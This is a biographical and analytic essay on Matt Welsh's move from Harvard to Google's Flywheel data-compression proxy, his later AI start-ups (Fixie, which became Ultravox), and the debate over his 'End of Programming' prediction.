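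Welsh's criticism of how universities treat teaching was better founded. Promotion committees ask for letters from outside experts, who have no idea how well a candidate teaches. He wrote that a professor who wanted tenure would do best to repeat the same course for eight years and use the time saved to write papers. Harvard had recently cut teaching assistants to save money. Welsh thought it could afford to hire more staff, as Google did when people were overworked, but he still considered Harvard about as supportive as any university.

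### Founding a company

Madden suggested starting a company as a third option. He argued that universities often support professors who do this, and that a professor with tenure has a job to return to if the company fails. He asked why Welsh would go to Google and work on someone else's vision instead. Welsh answered that he was "too lazy" to do a start-up, and that selling something was another kind of overhead that would keep him from programming. He told the anonymous job applicant that he didn't have the constitution for a start-up and should have tried at 25.

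Welsh added that Harvard's computer scientists had little start-up culture. Mitzenmacher named three who had founded successful companies. Another colleague, evidently Margo Seltzer, counted at least five companies among the 17 or so professors. Welsh admitted that he had been comparing Harvard with Berkeley and Stanford during the internet boom, and that he had perhaps been too busy seeking tenure to notice. But he couldn't remember any Harvard computer scientist taking leave to start a company while he was there.

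He didn't mention AID Networks, the medical-sensor start-up he had co-founded. It appears in his speaker's biography for *A New Era of Resource Responsibility for Sensor Networks*, a talk he gave as an associate professor, between 2007 and 2010, fairly close to the time of the "too lazy" remark. The company may have grown out of the Advanced Health and Disaster Aid Network, a wireless system for sorting casualties that he and others described in a 2007 paper. This is a guess, based on the similar names and the shared focus on emergency medicine. He could have helped start the company without running it day to day, which would make the biography consistent with his remark. Even so, he had come closer to founding a company than his replies suggested.

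### Building Flywheel

Welsh moved to Seattle in 2011 to start a team that would make the web faster on phones. Welsh (2015) described the team's first few months as very academic. Nobody on the team understood why mobile pages were slow, so they built Velodrome, a tool that loaded pages on phones and tablets day and night and measured what happened. Keeping the phones running without restarting them by hand every few hours was surprisingly hard.

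Google already had software called PageSpeed that made web pages load faster, but each site's owner had to install it or sign up for it. Welsh's team wanted something users could turn on themselves, and they began Flywheel in late 2011.

Flywheel is a proxy, a server that sits between a browser and the websites it visits. When a user turns it on, Chrome requests pages through Google's server instead of directly from the site. The server fetches the full-size page over a link where capacity is cheap, compresses it and sends the smaller version over the mobile connection to the user's phone. Proxies of this kind typically re-encode pictures in a more compact format and remove repetition from text.

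At first the team mainly wanted speed. One plan was to guess which pages a user would visit next and fetch them early. But Chrome's leaders cared more about compression, because many people in poorer countries paid a lot for mobile data. Fetching pages that went unread would have increased their bills. The team found compression much easier than speed and changed its goal.

This made PageSpeed a poor foundation. In early 2013 Michael Piatek, one of the first engineers on the team, persuaded Welsh to rewrite Flywheel in Go, a programming language developed at Google. They agreed to give up if they had little to show after a couple of months. The PageSpeed service had grown to about 270,000 lines of code, which several teams shared. The new program had 25,000, including 13,000 lines of tests, and Welsh's team could change it without negotiating with anyone. He deleted the old version himself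 that November.

Agababov, Buettner and colleagues (2015) reported in *Flywheel* that the service halved the size of the pages it handled for the median user. At that rate, a data plan covers twice as many of these pages. However, half of users saved less than that, and the figure excludes everything that didn't pass through the proxy. The proxy couldn't compress pages encrypted between the site and the browser, because it couldn't read them. The saving on a whole phone bill would therefore usually have been below 50%.

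The team also had to cope with websites that stopped responding. Requests for these sites piled up at the proxy, much the same problem that Welsh had designed SEDA to handle. Other sites, and some of the equipment between them and Google, didn't follow the web's technical standards.

### How the move turned out

Flywheel is a fair test of what Welsh expected in 2010, and the results are mixed. It wasn't especially quick to reach users. Google released it to all Chrome users on phones in January 2014, about two and a half years after the team thought of it. Welsh blamed setbacks, mostly outside the team's control, for at least six months of that time, and was sure a start-up would have been quicker. He also lost some say over the problem when Chrome's leaders changed the project's aim.

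He was right about scale. By April 2015 more than a tenth of Chrome's mobile users had turned Flywheel on, with higher shares in Brazil and India, and it handled billions of requests a day. No start-up or university could have put it into a browser that so many people already had. The Flywheel paper used measurements from millions of those users, which no university group could have collected by itself.

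The later figures come from Welsh's own résumé, which lists more than 650 million users for Flywheel and tens of billions of requests a day. He also credits his team's work there with the growth of Chrome to more than a billion users in emerging markets. The team probably helped, but Chrome also came with many Android phones, and far more people were buying those phones.

Welsh published much less at Google. His own list has ten papers from 2008, but only five from 2011 until he left in 2019. Two of those five are about swarms of tiny flying robots, work he had apparently begun at Harvard. Even the Flywheel paper depended on an intern, the Berkeley PhD student Colin Scott, who came specifically to collect data and write the paper because the engineers were too busy running the service.

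Flywheel, which Google first released as Chrome Data Saver and later called Lite mode, lasted eight years. Google's *Sunsetting Chrome Lite mode in M100 and older* (2022) announced that it would end on 29 March of that year. Mobile data had become cheaper in many countries, and Google had found other ways to reduce Chrome's data use.

By then Welsh had been gone for three years. He preferred building to managing, but the Seattle team he led had grown to more than 40 engineers. He told Pressman in 2019 that he was no longer learning much and had started looking around Seattle's start-ups. Xnor.ai appealed to him because its work involved more than "turning the crank" on existing technology and was close to his old speciality of small, cheap devices. Pressman remarked that Welsh could afford the risk after more than eight years at Google. Welsh joined Xnor.ai as an engineer and did not have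 to find investors and customers until he co-founded Fixie.ai.

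## AI start-ups, Ultravox and "The End of Programming"

Xnor.ai got its image-recognition models to run on cheap devices by compressing them and adapting them to low-power processors. Welsh also lists AI2GO, a free kit that let programmers add one of the company's models to a product with a few lines of code. After Apple bought the company, his team worked on making models train and run faster on Apple's chips.

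OctoML dealt with a related problem, the variety of hardware. A model that runs well on one chip may run slowly on another, and tuning it by hand for each takes much skilled work. OctoML's online service did this automatically, using Apache TVM, an open-source compiler for machine-learning models. Welsh managed the engineers and wrote some of the code. Both jobs were fairly close to his earlier work on nesC.

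### Fixie's agents

Welsh, who in 2010 had called himself too lazy for a start-up, founded Fixie.ai in 2022 with Justin Uberti, Zach Koch and Hessam Bagherinezhad. Welsh was initially chief executive; Uberti, a former engineering leader at Google, was chief technology officer; Koch ran product; and Bagherinezhad ran AI (SiliconANGLE, 2023). GeekWire reported that the company raised $17 million in a seed round. Investors included the venture capital firm Madrona, whose *Agents of Change* describes Fixie as the firm's third time working with Welsh, after Xnor.ai and OctoML.

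Koch later became chief executive in Welsh's place, according to AI Engineer's *Fixie.ai*. The date of the change is unclear.

Fixie's first product connected language models to a company's own data and software. A language model by itself has no access to current information such as how many pairs of shoes a shop has in stock. Fixie's customers could write a small program, called an agent, that let the model retrieve this information.

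In his May 2023 talk *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh (2023) showed an agent that reports share prices. The programmer writes a short function that fetches a price from a financial website, plus a couple of example questions and answers. The examples show the model how to call the function and which ticker symbol to use. When a user asks about Apple, the model produces a request for the price of AAPL. The function returns $155.33, and the model puts the figure into an English sentence.

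A larger task could involve several agents. For a customer complaint, one might fetch the order history, another check the stock, and others issue a return label and draft the reply. The model selected which agents to use. Welsh also showed how to make an agent from a list of web pages without writing a function.

### How Ultravox handles speech

Fixie began experimenting with voice around spring 2023. In its first system, Fixie Voice, a speech recogniser transcribed the user's words, a language model composed an answer, and a third program read it aloud. Ultravox (2024) described the results as better than Siri or Alexa but still "fake". The system handled pauses and other people's voices poorly. Each program added delay, and the transcript did not record the speaker's tone.

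Ultravox removes the first step. Language models don't work on letters directly. Software cuts text into short pieces and turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers that the model can calculate with. Ultravox produces vectors from sound instead:

1. An audio encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors.
2. A trained component converts these into vectors of the kind that the language model normally gets from text.
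3. The language model processes them along with any written instructions, and composes a reply as text.
4. A separate program turns the text into speech.

According to Willison (2024), the first public version of Ultravox combined Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, with Meta's Llama 3. Willison called it half of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that could take in and produce sound. He tried the demonstration and found the delay very short.

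Skipping the transcript can prevent some mistakes. In *Meet Ultravox*, Koch (2025) gives the example of a caller in India discussing food delivery who mentions Zomato, a delivery company. A recogniser may write "tomato", leaving the language model with only the wrong word. Ultravox can use the earlier conversation as it interprets the sound.

It is less clear how much of the speaker's tone gets through, since Whisper's makers trained it to transcribe words. The company's main early test, speech translation, mostly measures whether the model got the words and their meaning right. So does a later test, Big Bench Audio, which is a set of spoken reasoning questions. Ultravox (2025) reported that version 0.7 scored 91.8% on it when answering at once and 97% when reasoning first, the best result of any speech model at the time. By then the company had replaced Llama with GLM 4.6, a much larger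 model with 355 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so some of the high score probably came from the new language model rather than from better handling of sound.

Welsh had already left when Willison tried the first release in June 2024, so he can't take credit for that version. He was there for the voice experiments and perhaps for the start of Ultravox. Koch wrote in June 2025 that Ultravox had been the company's full-time focus for "the past couple of years", which would mean since about mid-2023.

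Koch was announcing the company's new name, Ultravox AI. In January 2026 the company began offering its customers voices from Inworld (Ultravox, 2026). On 2 October, *Seattle voice AI startup Ultravox, formerly known as Fixie, acquired by Inworld* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that Inworld had bought Ultravox. Neither side disclosed the price, so it is hard to say how well the investors did. Stiffler puts total funding at $17 million, the same as the 2023 seed round, which suggests that the company raised little or nothing afterwards.

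### Aryn and Palantir

Aryn was closer to Fixie's original idea than Ultravox was. Its 2025 paper, which Welsh lists as "The Design of an LLM-powered Unstructured Analytics System", is about data that isn't organized in tables. A database can quickly count last year's accidents by cause if somebody has entered the causes in a column. If the causes appear only in thousands of written reports, someone or something has to read the reports first, and language models make that affordable. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much of the work Welsh did.

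Little is public about what Welsh builds at Palantir. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, a Communications of the ACM article that appears to date from 2025, mentions that he works there, so he had probably joined by then.

### What Welsh predicted

Welsh wrote *The End of Programming* while running Fixie. It appeared in January 2023 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a leading society for computer scientists. He began with what he called classical computer science, in which people turn ideas into programs that other people can read. He expected this practice to die out, and made two predictions that are easy to confuse.

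Welsh made two predictions in "The End of Programming". The first was that AI would write programs, with people "relegated to, at best, a supervisory role". The second went much further: most tasks would need no program in the usual sense, because a large model would do them itself. An engineer would give the model a few good examples and check how well it had learned, which Welsh compared to teaching a child. Ordinary programs would survive for simple jobs that didn't justify running a huge model, and AI would write those too.

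He argued that early computer scientists probably thought everyone in the field would always need to understand processors and binary arithmetic, yet he was willing to bet that 99% of people writing software now have almost no idea how a processor works. He thought the same would happen with programming languages. As evidence of how fast AI was improving, he noted that the second version of the image generator DALL-E came out only 15 months after the first and was far better.

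Language models are less dependable than processors, which weakens the comparison between them. Programmers can ignore the processor because it carries out the same instruction the same way every time, and compilers are nearly as dependable, but a language model may misunderstand a request or answer it differently on another day. Welsh knew this, and described the new building blocks of computing as "temperamental, mysterious, adaptive agents". He thought they were already beyond formal proof, which can establish mathematically what an ordinary program will do.

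His main worry about risk was that nobody understands how large models work. He wrote that researchers keep discovering abilities that nobody deliberately trained into the models, and that the only way to find a model's limits is to test it. Yet he expected such systems to fly aircraft, run power grids and possibly govern countries. He said people are right to worry about a superintelligent AI running out of control. He gave all this a few sentences and proposed no safeguards. Later, on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he discussed moral choices and how to avoid an erosion of trust.

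Welsh argued that students would no longer need to learn C++ or how to add an item to a binary tree, a standard way of organising data, just as engineering students no longer learn to use a slide rule. He said he would be amazed if universities still taught computer science around programming in 30 years, or even 10. On a slide in the May 2023 talk, he dated the slide rule 1859–1975 and computer science 1959–2030. The talk was full of jokes, so 2030 may not be a serious forecast. He still expected some people to learn the old skills for specialised jobs, much as electrical engineers do.

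### The price of a programmer

In the talk, Welsh also calculated the cost of replacing a software engineer with AI. He put an engineer's salary and benefits at $312,000 a year, or $1,200 per working day. He assumed that an engineer adds about 100 lines of code a day and that a line is about 10 tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens. The total on his slide is 12 cents a day, although his figures come to 2 cents.

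That slip is trivial compared with $1,200. A bigger problem is that he counted only the tokens in the finished code. An engineer also reads existing code, discards failed attempts and works out what the customer needs. An AI system doing the same work has to process many more tokens than end up in the program. Welsh's own "software team of the future" also kept two people on the payroll, a product manager to say what to build and a reviewer to check the code.

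Welsh stood to gain financially if companies replaced programs with language models, because they would need something like Fixie's platform to connect the models to their data. He was open about this, and partway through the talk he announced "a word from our sponsors" and spent several slides on Fixie's products. His share-price example undercuts his larger prediction a little, because it depends on a function that somebody wrote in Python, an ordinary programming language.

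### The case that people must still specify and check

*The Premature Obituary of Programming* (Yellin, 2023) took the opposite view in the same magazine a month later, probably too soon to be a direct reply. The blog post *On the Future of Programming* (2023) reprints Yellin's opening. He was impressed by the systems of the time, such as OpenAI's Codex, which suggested code to programmers, but he thought their effects would be more incremental than the headlines implied. He argued that to go further, the systems would need help from older methods, including program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that meets an exact description.

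Yellin disputed only Welsh's prediction that a person could describe a program in plain English and get working code back. He explicitly accepted that trained models would take over many problems that people now solve with ordinary programs.

A plain English request can leave open what a program should do. Suppose a shop asks an AI system for software to handle refunds. Should a customer who used a voucher get back cash, a new voucher or some of each? The system can pick a sensible rule, but only the shop can say whether that is the rule it wants. Someone has to notice the question, and a description that settled every such question in advance would be nearly as long and exact as a program.

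Bertrand Meyer, a veteran software engineering researcher, has two main objections to AI programming. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) argues that working out what a program should do is one of the hardest parts of software engineering, and that writing instructions for an AI system is the same task. He also objects that language models make things up, while a program is useful only if it is correct or very nearly so. He proposes having AI write the code and proof software check it against an exact specification.

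Meyer's proposal partly answers Welsh's claim about formal proof. Nobody can prove what a large model will do in general, but a program it writes is ordinary code that proof software can check. If the model does the task itself instead of writing a program, as Welsh's larger prediction holds, people can test its behaviour but can prove much less about it.

In *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, Hüttel (2025) drew on complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for any computer. He concluded that it is unreasonable to expect ChatGPT and similar software to be a general tool for producing programs. Theory rules out a method that finds a correct program for every possible specification. But human programmers face the same limits and still write useful software, so these limits are a weak reason to expect programming to remain a human job.

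Welsh answered the question about specifications in the vibe coding article. Vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, means telling an AI system in plain language what to build and using the result without paying much attention to the code. Welsh said that someone who asks a friend to pick up some grapefruit doesn't list every step, because the friend can work out the rest. He expected people to instruct computers in the same way. He also pointed out that nobody, not even a room full of Turing Award winners, could write down a program for summarising an article, though language models summarise articles every day.

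The summary is the better example. Tasks like that never had an exact specification, and the model has replaced a program nobody could have written. The grapefruit example works because a mistake does little harm and the buyer will see it at once. A mistake in the refund software might go unnoticed for months. How much people need to specify and check therefore depends a lot on the task, and on how well the system can guess what they want and find its own errors.

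### Who writes the code now

Welsh has been much closer than Yellin about how much code AI would write. Google said in late 2024 that AI generated about a quarter of its new code. By the end of 2026, less than four years after both articles, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, a change that is hard to call incremental.

Some experienced programmers have changed their minds about whether programmers can be replaced. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) is by a software engineer with decades of experience who had seen several products that were supposed to make programmers unnecessary. Until about late 2025, the engineer largely agreed with an old joke that a specification precise enough to replace programmers already has a name, "code". Gorelik (2026), in *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, remains skeptical. Gorelik teaches in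 a computer science department, uses the AI programming tool Claude Code every day, and traces the same prediction back to 1959, which has returned every ten or fifteen years since. That record is a good reason for caution, but the earlier tools still needed a person to write out the logic, and the current ones often don't.

Welsh's larger prediction has been less accurate so far, because AI models that do the work directly have not replaced most software. Programming tools such as Claude Code produce a great many programs in ordinary languages, which people can still read, run and correct. In 2025 Welsh described vibe coding as only a step towards machines that don't need programming at all, so he would presumably say it is too early to judge.

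The remaining disagreement is largely about who can supervise the machines. In *The end of programming as we know it*, Tim O'Reilly, whose company published *Running Linux*, argues that programming is changing as it did when compilers and then the web made old skills obsolete. Each time, the number of programmers grew. He thinks people will still need to know how programming works, and that those who know most will get the most out of AI.

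The best experiment in the vibe coding article is evidence against that last claim. In trials with about 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, a randomly chosen group got GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Developers with the tool completed over 25% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained 27–39%, and senior ones only 8–13%. But everyone in the trials was already a professional programmer, and Copilot was much weaker than the tools of 2026. A university therefore can't use the results to judge whether someone who has never learned to program could catch a serious mistake in AI-written code.

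Gorelik reports that each year fewer students want to learn to program. This fits Welsh's forecast for education, though some students may be staying away because they have heard predictions like his.
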